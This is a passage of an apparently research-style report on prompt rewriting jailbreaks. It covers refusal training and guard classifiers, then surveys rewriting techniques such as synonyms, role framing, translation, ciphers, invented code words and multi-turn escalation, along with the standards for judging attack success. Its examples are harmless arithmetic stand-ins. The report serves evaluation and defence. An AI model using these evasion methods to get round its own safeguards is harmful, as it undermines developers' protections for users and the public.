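# Prompt rewriting attacks on language models: semantic drift, edit strength and jailbreak success

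## Background: refusals, guards and jailbreaks

In a prompt rewriting attack, an attacker tries to get a language model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. The attacker keeps the underlying request but changes its wording, form or encoding, hoping that the model will still understand it but no longer decline. These attacks are a type of jailbreak. Developers and outside researchers use them to find a model's weaknesses before malicious users do. The results can also help show whether a model's refusals depend on the meaning of a request or only on its usual wording.

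### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers usually start by training a large language model on web pages, books and code to predict each next word from the words before it, as described in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023). At this stage the model has no particular habit of refusing anything. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it again on instructions paired with good answers, and usually also on judgements of which answers are better. Safety training is the part of this second round that teaches the model to decline certain requests.

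In its simplest form, safety training uses pairs of requests and responses. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, uses a small training set of 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions, each paired with an ordinary answer. The harmless half is included because a model that sees only refusals in training can learn to refuse everything. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) strikes the same balance with a mathematical weight that sets how much safety counts against usefulness during training.

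Such a list doesn't state a rule, so the model has to infer from the examples what the refused requests have in common. It may learn to rely on a topic, a tone or a few telltale words, and can then answer a request that has the same aim but none of those features. Wei and colleagues (2023) called this problem "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model has abilities in areas its safety training didn't cover. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as one of two standard explanations of why jailbreaks work. The other is that a model's training objectives compete, so its training to be helpful can override its training to refuse.

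A model can refuse without apologizing, so refusal needs a definition. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it withheld the core information, even if the reply looked helpful. By that standard, a friendly reply that offers only generalities would count as a refusal.

### What a guard adds

Many commercial systems supplement the model's own refusals with a guard, a separate classifier that flags harmful prompts or answers. A guard can check the prompt before it reaches the model or check the answer after the model writes it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both kinds for cybersecurity. They are smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the model from responding when the request or the output looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for the same model, flagged requests go to a less capable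 model and the user is notified, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Because the guard is separate from the model, a developer can release the same model both with and without it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

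The position of the guard matters a good deal for rewriting attacks. A guard that checks the prompt has to recognise the request despite the attacker's disguise, and it is often a smaller system than the model it protects. A guard that checks the model's answer may be able to detect a request that the prompt concealed, if the answer is in plain language. This is one reason some attackers try to disguise the answer as well.

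Guards also flag some harmless prompts. The share they flag is called the false positive rate, and developers sometimes accept a high one on purpose. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Any measure of safety that counts only blocked attacks would miss these false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

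OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact. The layers can improve separately. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributes the increase to new techniques for training the model itself.

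### Jailbreaks and the people who attempt them

A jailbreak is any technique that bypasses a model's trained refusals, the guard or both. Some jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and aims instead to make serious jailbreaks slow and expensive to find.

The cost of jailbreaking a model varies widely between developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026, testers tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. They failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but needed less than $300 each to get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jailbreaks also vary in severity, which the industry has only recently begun to grade. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak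 on how much capability it gives the attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on the one used for software vulnerabilities.

Rewriting is one of several families of jailbreak. Others fill the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, or retrain the model. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt-rewriting attacks as those that change the surface form of a harmful request while preserving its intent. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from checking whether a rewrite has preserved the intent.

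An attacker who rewrites prompts needs very little access. Wu and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who can see some or all of a model's internal numbers and may be able to change them, from black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. An ordinary user of a commercial chat service has only black-box access, and is the natural attacker to assume when studying rewriting. This user cannot see inside the model, retrain it, edit the developer's standing instructions or read the guard's scores.

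Such a person can try again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. With *p* at 1%, ninety attempts bring the chance to about 60%. A real attacker may do better, because each refusal or block notice is a hint about what to change next.

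### Three texts and one harmless example

Every rewriting attack involves three texts. The original request is the plainly worded one that the target model, the model under attack, would refuse. The rewrite is the prompt the attacker sends instead. The answer is the target model's response to the rewrite.

Edit strength is how much a rewrite changes the text of the original request, regardless of meaning, and semantic drift is how much it changes the meaning. The model's answer has to be compared with the original request as well as the rewrite, because a model can respond sensibly to a rewrite that no longer asks for what the attacker wanted, or misread one that still does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model now of only historical interest. In 31 of the 50 final answers they read from one of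 their evaluation procedures, the model didn't refuse but simply translated the request back into English, so the attacker learned nothing.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a test model to refuse arithmetic. Someone asks it, "What is 17 times 24?" and it declines. The same person then writes, "A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats. How many seats does it have?" The edit is large, since almost none of the original wording remains apart from the two numbers, but the request is the same because answering it still means multiplying 17 by 24. The attack succeeds if the model replies 408.

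A slightly different rewrite keeps the same topic, numbers and style: "A hall has 17 rows and gains 24 more. How many rows does it have?" The model may well answer it, but the answer is now 41, because the rewrite no longer makes the original request. An evaluator who checks only whether the model refused would wrongly record a success.

The model can also cause wrong answers. If the test model responds to the good rewrite with 398, the rewrite is not at fault. The cause can be tested by giving the same prompt to a copy of the model that was never trained to refuse. If that copy gives the correct answer, 408, then either the refusal training or the method used to bypass it has interfered with the test model's arithmetic.

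### Why researchers use harmless stand-ins

The arithmetic model simplifies a real experimental design. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology and then attacked them. They avoided truly harmful requests for two reasons. Judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes rare expertise, which a language model acting as judge may also lack. There is also usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with, so nobody can tell whether a poor answer reflects the jailbreak or the model's own limits. A maths problem has a known answer, and the model before refusal training supplies the baseline. Researchers can also publish everything.

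Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, on maths questions paired with refusals. Both models then refused about 95% of grade-school maths problems. The training did little damage elsewhere, and the smaller model's score on humanities and social science questions went from 83.6% to 84.6%. Yet some attacks that got past the refusals reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%, a capability loss that the researchers named the "jailbreak tax". In one example, the jailbroken model explained its working in detail but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20, an error that a judge without the answer key could easily have missed.

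A stand-in model trained on a few thousand examples to refuse maths problems may be easier to jailbreak than a commercial model with years of safety work behind it, or may fail in different ways. To get closer to real safeguards, the same team reworded maths problems so that they mentioned dangerous subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model, refused 92.8% of them under its ordinary safety training. Success rates on stand-ins are therefore a poor guide to how secure a product is, though stand-ins provide much better evidence of how a rewrite affects the quality of an answer.

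### Request sets and embeddings

For harmful requests proper, researchers mostly draw on a few shared collections, which allow them to compare attacks on the same material:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a list of harmful requests with many near-duplicates, so that Nguyen and colleagues, like others before them, use a reduced set of 50.
- HarmBench, from 2024, contains 510 harmful behaviours, which Wu and colleagues sort both by function and by subject.
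- StrongREJECT, also from 2024, combines forbidden requests with instructions for scoring the answers on refusal, specificity and how convincing they are.

None of these has an answer key like a maths test, so researchers often use embeddings to check whether a rewrite stayed close to its original. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred or a few thousand, that a model assigns to a text. The numbers act as coordinates that give the text a direction in a space with many dimensions. Training pushes texts with similar meanings or uses towards similar directions, so a question about seats in a hall ends up nearer to one about chairs in a theatre than to a soup recipe. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, and it is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. It is easy to compute, but it measures general relatedness. "What is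 17 times 24?" and "What is 17 times 25?" differ by one digit and are likely to score as very similar, although the answers are 408 and 425. The question about 17 rows of 24 seats may well score lower against the first of these, although it asks for the same calculation.

### The central question

There are equally good reasons to expect a heavier rewrite to strengthen or weaken an attack. The further a prompt moves from the examples used in safety training, the less likely the model or its guard is to recognise it. But each change can also lose part of the request, and the target model has to recover what is left before it can answer.

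Early evidence supported the second view, at least for some attacks. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses with methods that substantially modify the instructions, and larger versions of Llama 3.1 did no better than smaller ones. Results from newer models complicate this view. Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran 28 jailbreaks against Claude models on harmless biology questions. Capability loss rose with the amount of text that an attack added (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). But the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, so a rewritten request that one model can't understand may still be clear to another.

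The amount of added text is also a crude measure of how far the request itself has changed. The most effective attack in the same study added text before the question without changing the question itself. It got past the guard in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced capability by less than 5%. The question for this report is therefore whether changing more of the request's own text strengthens an attack or destroys the original request.

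## The ways a prompt can be rewritten

Two rewrites can change the same amount of text and still read very differently. Sorting rewrites by the part of the request that changes shows what the target model has to infer before it can answer, and what a guard might detect.

### What can change

The smallest rewrites replace words with synonyms. For example, "What is 17 times 24?" becomes "What is 17 multiplied by 24?" The sentence structure, numbers and aim stay the same, and the model only has to interpret "multiplied by" as "times". A filter that searches for the word "times" will miss the rewrite, and nothing else about the text is unusual, so a guard has to recognise the request by its meaning.

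A rewrite can also keep the important words and change the form of the sentence. The question can become a command ("Tell me what 17 times 24 is"), an unfinished statement ("17 times 24 is") or a question about the past ("What was 17 times 24?"). The model has to recognize that all three call for the same answer. Tense makes no difference to arithmetic, but on other subjects the past tense may turn a request for instructions into a question about history. A keyword filter works as well on these versions as on the original, but a guard trained mainly on direct questions may do worse.

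Framing puts the request inside a story, gives the model a role or states a purpose. The hall with 17 rows of 24 seats is a story. "You are a cashier who has sold 17 tickets at 24 euros each. How much money did you take?" adds a role, and "I'm checking my daughter's homework. What is 17 times 24?" adds a purpose. The calculation stays the same, but the model has to separate it from the setting. In the seat and ticket examples, it also has to infer that it needs to multiply.

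Framing adds text that can reveal an attack, especially if the attacker reuses a well-known scenario, but many harmless prompts also contain stories and roles. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested specialised guards and general-purpose models acting as guards on prompts that included harmless requests in common jailbreak disguises, from role play to ciphers. The median false positive rate on these disguised harmless requests was 50.4% for the specialised guards and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. The researchers conclude that the specialised guards respond more to the form of an attack than to the harm in the request.

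A good translation changes every word of a prompt except the numbers but keeps the meaning. Current models understand French easily enough to answer "Combien font 17 fois 24 ?" Attackers tend to choose languages that are rare in training data, where models have had little safety training but may also understand less. Translation into these languages can also fail. When Waibl and colleagues had a language model translate 720 requests into them, 74 of the results failed a quality check after five attempts. A guard can easily identify a prompt's language, but blocking that language would also block many honest users, so the guard must either understand the language or translate the prompt first.

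Encoding replaces letters or words according to a fixed rule. If every letter moves thirteen places along the alphabet, "What is 17 times 24?" becomes "Jung vf 17 gvzrf 24?" Anyone who knows the rule can restore the original wording exactly, but the model has to identify the rule and reverse it without getting any letters wrong. Encoded text usually looks so unlike normal writing that a guard can notice it and try to decode it. Letters drawn as pictures out of keyboard characters are much harder to catch, and had the lowest median detection rate (11.6%) of the 13 techniques that Waibl and colleagues tested.

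An attacker may instead replace the key terms and define the replacements in the prompt, for example: "In this message, 'lantern' means 'multiplied by'. What is 17 lantern 24?" The rest of the sentence stays the same, and the model has to use the definition to recover the missing term. Unlike a synonym, "lantern" has this meaning only inside this prompt, so a guard that relies on ordinary meanings would treat the prompt as an odd question about lanterns. The traces of this rewrite are the definition and a word that doesn't fit its sentence. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers first gave GPT-4, now a historical model, harmless sentences in several ciphers to see which it could read. It did best with simple word substitution.

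Attackers often combine these changes. BET, an attack tool that Waibl and colleagues used, has 148 building blocks, of which 73 change how a request is framed and 75 change how it is expressed. The tool combined them in 843 ways. An attacker could also translate the question about seats into French and then shift the letters. The model would have to decode the letters, understand the French and recognise the multiplication. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others, it would complete all three about 73% of the time.

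Small models do seem to lose requests in this way. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies and ran a large set of attacks, including many rewriting attacks. They counted how often a model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but a harmless one to the version altered by an attack. This happened in 4.2% of cases with six models accessed through online services, and in 20.3% with five small open-weight models. In some of these cases, the model had trouble understanding the rewritten request.

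### Where rewriting stops

Some of the best-known jailbreaks leave the request in plain words and append a string that a program has optimised to make a refusal less likely. If the request were "What is 17 times 24?", the attacker would send that question followed by what looks like gibberish. This is not rewriting, because the request is unchanged and the model doesn't have to recover it from a different wording.

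*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement of strings produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known method that appends a string to the request. Nearly 90% of the strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and ordinary prose scores far lower. Deleting an appended string restores the plain request, whereas a paraphrase or a story has no separate part to delete. However, a program can also optimise the words of the request itself, and the result is then a rewrite like any other.

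Framing comes close to this boundary because adding a purpose can leave every word of the question unchanged, as in the homework example. It can still reasonably be called rewriting, since a reader would take the purpose as part of what the user is asking. Orders about the reply, such as forbidding the model to refuse or dictating how its answer must begin, are different because they don't change what the user wants to know.

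Requests split over several turns are harder to classify. For example, a user might mention a hall with 17 rows, then add that each row has 24 seats, and finally ask how many people can sit down. The original request is in no single message but in all of them together, so this is a rewrite spread over a conversation. In other attacks, the user begins with innocent questions and builds on the model's replies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of Crescendo, which uses a series of seemingly harmless prompts to reach a jailbreak. The user's messages alone may never contain the original request, because the model has supplied part of the text. It makes sense to treat such attacks as a separate family, since there is no single rewrite to compare with the original.

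Hiding instructions in a document is not rewriting either, because the words stay the same and reach the model through material it reads on another user's behalf. Shayegani and colleagues imagine a dishonest seller who plants text on a product page so that a shopper's browser assistant will recommend the product. An attacker could similarly hide "What is 17 times 24?" on a web page and wait for someone to ask the test model to summarize the page. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and separates it from direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. If the attacker also encoded the hidden question, the attack would be both an injection and a rewrite.

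### From fooled classifiers to automated rewriting

Rewriting attacks are older than chatbots. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built a program called TextFooler that replaced words in news articles and reviews until a text classifier changed its verdict. They wanted people to give the altered text the same label as before, to judge that it meant the same and to find it natural. Their formal version has two conditions:

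*F*(*X*_adv) ≠ *F*(*X*) and Sim(*X*_adv, *X*) ≥ ε

Here *F* is the classifier, *X* the original text, *X*_adv the altered text, Sim a similarity score and ε the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. On film reviews from IMDB, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of only 6.1% of the words.

Rewriting attacks on chat models also have to preserve meaning, but a jailbreak tries to bring out an ability that the model has, while earlier attacks tried to make a model commit an error (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023). A rewritten request therefore fails if the chat model misunderstands it, unlike a TextFooler attack, which works by getting a classifier to misjudge the text.

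People wrote the early chatbot jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. The most famous, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), told ChatGPT to play a character of that name. Many of these prompts were ready-made wrappers, and *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes the popular ones it tested as needing no alteration. In 2023, Wei and colleagues designed attacks more systematically, to exploit either a conflict between a model's objectives or a gap in its safety training. They tested these attacks on the older models GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) examines how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. The same researchers then built a prototype that generated jailbreaks automatically.

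By then language models were already doing much of the writing. Yi and colleagues describe a method called PAIR, in which one model drafts a prompt, sends it to the target model and revises it. GPTFUZZER mutates existing jailbreaks and uses another model to judge the results. ReNeLLM rewords the request and then places it inside an ordinary-looking task. Kazuhiro Takemoto had the target model itself rephrase the request. Automation has made it easy to produce many rewrites, but they are still paraphrases, stories, translations and so on, and the target model still has to interpret them.

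### How published taxonomies divide the field

Researchers have sorted jailbreaks by several different principles. NIST follows Wei and colleagues in grouping manual attacks by why the model fails. Yi and colleagues group attacks on closed models by how the attacker builds the prompt, which may involve filling in a template, rewriting, or handing the work to another model. Hong and colleagues start from the attacker's access and then look at the technique, giving each attack every label that fits. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, use seven families based on the main mechanism. The same technique can therefore end up in very different company:

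| Technique | NIST | Yi and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Mismatched generalisation | Prompt rewriting, when a genetic search finds them | Prompt modification (substitution) | Encoding and obfuscation |
| Translation | Mismatched generalisation | Prompt rewriting | Prompt modification (encoding) | Encoding and obfuscation |
| Role or story | Competing objectives | Template completion | Prompt modification (intent concealment) | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
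| Optimised suffix | Optimisation-based attacks | Gradient-based attacks | White-box optimisation | Automatic attacks, outside the seven families |
| Gradual escalation over turns | Automated red teaming | No separate class | Multi-turn techniques | Data poisoning |

The term "prompt rewriting" has no settled meaning. Wu and colleagues use it for any new surface form that preserves the intent. Yi and colleagues limit it to ciphers, rare languages and prompts from genetic search. *HSF* (2024), a paper on defences, applies it to prompts built by optimisation, including those with appended strings. Wu and colleagues list such strings under gradient-based attacks in one passage and under rewriting in another. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) treats rewriting as one step in a template attack and classifies masking a sensitive word as steganography, the hiding of messages.

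Other papers classify rewrites differently. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) gives translation its own class. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) puts persuasive prompts under generation by a language model, a category based on who wrote the prompt rather than what was changed. Average success rates for "prompt rewriting" may therefore cover quite different attacks in different papers.

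Broad classes also hide the differences that matter most for the effect of heavier edits. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian model, and the encoding and obfuscation family had the lowest success rate of the seven, at 9.4% of 139 conversations. That family includes both paraphrases, which any reader can follow, and ciphers, which the model must decode, so the figure can't show which of them failed, or whether the model refused the prompts or misunderstood them.

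A taxonomy can still help a model detect jailbreaks. When Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to spot jailbreak attempts in 91 conversations, it recognised 65.9% without their taxonomy and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. All 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so the test didn't measure whether the taxonomy also led GPT-5 to flag more harmless conversations.

*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) argues that existing schemes classify attacks by their form or by how someone produced them, and neglect the attacker's aim. Its scheme sorts harmful prompts by type of cyberattack, such as phishing or denial of service. This may suit a security team that needs to know which threats it faces. It is less useful for studying rewriting, because a successful rewrite has the same aim as the original request and would fall in the same class.

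## When a rewritten prompt still makes the same request

When a model refuses a prompt but answers a rewritten version, the rewrite is a jailbreak only if it still makes the same request. Otherwise, the model has answered a different question. Researchers use several standards to decide whether two requests are the same, often without saying which, and a rewrite can meet one standard but fail another.

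### Three standards of sameness

Under the strictest standard, same meaning, the two sentences must be paraphrases of each other. A looser standard, same aim, requires that someone reading both prompts would conclude that the asker wants the same thing. Under the third standard, same answer, a full answer to the rewrite must also answer the original request. The table applies all three to rewrites of "What is 17 times 24?"

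| Rewrite | Same meaning | Same aim | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 multiplied by 24?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Can you tell me what 17 times 24 is?" | Not literally | Yes | Yes |
| "Roughly what is 17 times 24?" | No | More or less | No |
| "A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats. How many seats does it have?" | No | No | Yes |
| "What is 17 plus 24?" | No | No | No |

Replacing "times" with "plus" changes only one word, but the new prompt fails every standard because its answer is 41. The question about the hall means something different from the original, and a reader would probably think the asker was planning an event. Yet its answer, "408 seats", gives the attacker the number the model refused to provide. The request for a rough figure seems to have much the same aim as the original, but "about 400" answers it fully without answering the original.

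A rewritten prompt still makes the same request if a full answer to it also answers the original, even if an answer to the original wouldn't fully answer the rewrite. For example, suppose the original prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the rewrite is "List the first 30 multiples of 17". The rewrite asks for more, so 408 alone would be a poor reply to it. But a complete list includes 408 in 24th place, which gives the attacker the answer.

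This standard also needs a limit on how much work the attacker may do afterwards. Dropping the word "seats" is trivial, and translating a reply from French is nearly as easy. Without a limit, a lesson in long multiplication would count as an answer to "What is 17 times 24?", since the attacker could use it to work out the result. A reasonable rule is that the attacker may convert the answer into another form but must not have to supply the knowledge or skill that the model withheld.

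### The standard a jailbreak claim needs

Anyone who reports a jailbreak is claiming that the attacker obtained what the model had refused to give. The test should therefore be whether the rewritten prompt calls for the same answer as the original. Requiring the same meaning would be too strict, because it would exclude the hall question and most other attacks that use stories. In rare cases it would also be too weak, because a rewrite can keep the meaning and still change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which may do this when the task is to say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English.

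"Same aim" is hard to define. It could mean what the attacker wants, but then every rewrite passes, even the one that mistakenly says "plus", because the attacker still wanted 408. If it means what a reader would infer from the prompt, a good disguise fails because it hides the aim.

Judges of intent can also be too lenient. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes an attack that rewords prompts and uses a language model to check that each rewrite keeps the core intent. The model is told to accept any pair that would arguably lead to similar outcomes and to reject only pairs with clearly different goals or topics. One example pairs a request for a story about a lost dog finding home with a request for a tale about a pet's journey back to its family. A story about a cat would satisfy the second request but not the first. The difference hardly matters for a story, but a judge this lenient might accept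 "What is 17 times 25?" as a rewrite of the arithmetic question.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worried that turning a malicious prompt into a narrative might make it benign, so that apparent jailbreaks would only reflect easier questions. They gave the original prompt to a version of Gemini without safety training and used its reply as a baseline. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and produced a reply at least as harmful as the baseline. For the arithmetic model, this would mean comparing its reply about the hall with an unrestricted copy's reply to "What is 17 times 24?"

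Two replies could be equally harmful in different ways, so comparing their levels of harm doesn't fully show whether their content matches. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators to check that the output satisfies the attacker's original intent and doesn't merely break some unrelated rule.

It still helps to check the prompts, because the reply alone may not explain a failure. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing models, separates three kinds of failure: the target model may recognise the harm and refuse, the rewrite may have distorted or weakened the original intent, or the prompt may give too little context for a substantive reply. Some researchers check both prompts and replies. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) had models and people verify the intent of rewrites, then graded answers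 against the original request.

### Four constraints from attacks on classifiers

The same problem arose with TextFooler and other early attacks on text classifiers. Papers on these attacks defined success in different ways, so Morris and colleagues proposed a common definition. An attack has to achieve its goal and also satisfy every constraint that applies in its setting:

*G*(*F*, *x*_adv) = true, and *C*_i(*x*, *x*_adv) = true for each *i*

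Here *F* is the model, *x* is the original text, *x*_adv is the altered text, *G* tests whether the attack achieved its goal, and each *C*_i is a constraint. Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint and show how altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" could violate each one.

- Meaning: "a winter's day" says something else.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" contains an error, though the meaning is clear.
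- Overlap: scrambling the spelling of several words changes too many characters, even if a reader can still make out the line.
- Lack of suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered Shakespeare.

Morris and colleagues then tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, against these constraints. People rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and the required average was at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack scored 2.70. The researchers avoided asking whether two passages were "similar", since people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

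TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9% when its rewrites had to meet stricter requirements for meaning and grammar. The rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets tested. BERT is now a historical model, but the result still matters for measuring attacks, because most of TextFooler's apparent strength came from changes that the stricter rules excluded. Loose rules had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack's search method did better once both had to satisfy the same constraints. Success rates from two jailbreak papers are just as hard to compare if rewrites that count in one would be excluded from the other.

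Only some of the four constraints matter when the target is a chat model. A rewrite must still preserve meaning, in the sense that it calls for the same answer. It doesn't have to be grammatical, since a model can answer "wat is 17 tims 24". Errors matter only if they cause the model to misread the request or help a guard detect it. The rewrite doesn't have to overlap with the original wording either, since even a faithful translation would fail that test. Researchers may still want to constrain overlap so that they can compare rewrites of similar size, but this controls edit strength and can't show that the request stayed the same.

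The requirement that edits not arouse suspicion changes more in a jailbreak. TextFooler's edits had to look natural to human readers, but a jailbreak attacker both writes the prompt and reads the answer, so no one else needs to find the text convincing. Morris and colleagues mention a similar case in which people share illegal PDFs. Readers know that someone has altered the file but don't mind if the content is intact. If a guard checks the prompt, however, the rewrite has to avoid triggering it, and what triggers a guard may differ from what makes a person suspicious.

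### From "how" to "why"

Some rewrites are hard to classify because they change the kind of answer the prompt calls for. "How do I multiply 17 by 24?" might become "Why does long multiplication work?" A good answer to the second question would explain place value and might never multiply 17 by 24. If the rewritten prompt also says "Show me with 17 and 24", the answer will include the product, 408.

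*Friend or Foe* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of making a harmful request look like a request for information. One changes "how" to "why" and also asks for a typical example of how the thing is usually done. The "why" makes the prompt look innocent, while the request for an example keeps most of the original content. Without that request, the "why" question would often fail the same-answer standard, even if a model readily answered it.

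The other four changes, to the person, tense, voice or mood of the request, raise the same issue to different degrees. "How do cashiers multiply 17 by 24?" preserves the original request in full. An answer to "How did the ancient Egyptians multiply 17 by 24?" would describe a method based on doubling, which still gives 408. On a subject where methods have changed, though, a historical answer might be useless today.

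Ding and colleagues tested their rewrites on five models, including two small models from 2024 that are now of historical interest. Changing "how" to "why" raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from 0–4% to 63–86%, depending on the model and request set. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, but a harmful reply doesn't necessarily answer the original request, so these rates may overstate the attack's success.

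The researchers also gave four models 100 rewritten prompts covering all five changes and asked whether the user wanted to do something harmful, learn about a subject in general, or defend against the harm. The models chose general learning in 94% to 99% of cases. For the original requests, they chose the harmful purpose at least 99% of the time.

Ding and colleagues see this as evidence that models misread intent. That is convincing when a full answer to the rewritten prompt would still serve the attacker. But if a "why" question asks only for an explanation, "general knowledge" is the right choice on the multiple-choice test. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that missed a disguised request from one that correctly understood a changed request.

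### From usable content to an explanation

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) shows especially clearly that answering a prompt can differ from answering the original request. Most of the study concerns persuasion and tests whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one, but one experiment changed what the user would receive. Jordan distinguishes "operational" requests, which ask for something usable such as a procedure, script or template, from "inert" ones, which ask only for an opinion or explanation.

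Jordan began with borderline prompts from public test sets, choosing ones that a particular model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. None came from the plainly harmful group. For 265 pairings of a model with an operational prompt, a language model wrote an inert version on the same topic, and that version passed a check. Jordan then sent each inert version to the paired model four times. The model answered all four times in 263 of the 265 cases, or in 257 under a stricter rule for replies on which the two judges disagreed.

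A borderline prompt can get four answers in a row by luck, so Jordan estimated how often this would happen if the rewriting had no effect. Suppose a model refused a prompt *r* times in *n* earlier attempts. Jordan represented the uncertainty about its true refusal probability *p* with a Beta(1 + *r*, 1 + *n* − *r*) distribution, which gives more weight to values close to the observed rate. The chance of getting *k* answers in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over that distribution. For a prompt refused twice in four attempts, the chance of four answers in a row is about 12%. Over all 265 cases, Jordan expected about 29 to be answered every time. A more cautious calculation, based on new replies to the original prompts, raised this to at most 82, still far below 263.

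Jordan designed the rewrites to ask for something different and doesn't present them as jailbreaks, but an evaluator who counted only refusals could mistake them for a nearly perfect attack. For example, if "What is 17 times 24?" were rewritten as "What is multiplication?", a model trained to refuse arithmetic questions might explain repeated addition, but the asker still wouldn't have the answer to the original question, 408.

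Jordan instructed the judges to count a reply as compliance if it did the requested task with a different framing, but as a refusal if it did another task, such as giving marketing tips to a user who requested a fake review. The judges applied this rule to the prompt the model had received. If they had graded the same explanations against the original prompts, they would probably have recorded many of them as refusals.

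The line between usable content and explanation is sometimes unclear. Two models that sorted prompts into operational and inert agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, but another pair agreed on only 75.9% of 399 borderline cases. An explanation can also contain everything the attacker needs, for example if the prompt is "Explain multiplication, using 17 and 24 as your example." The evaluator then has to read the reply to tell whether it serves the original request.

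Jordan acknowledges that the experiment lacks a useful control, paraphrases that reword the prompts but still ask for the same usable content. Some prompts may have become acceptable because of their new wording rather than because they asked for less. The result is strong evidence that changing the request can remove refusals, but it doesn't show how well a faithful paraphrase would have worked.

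### From a real setting to a fictional one

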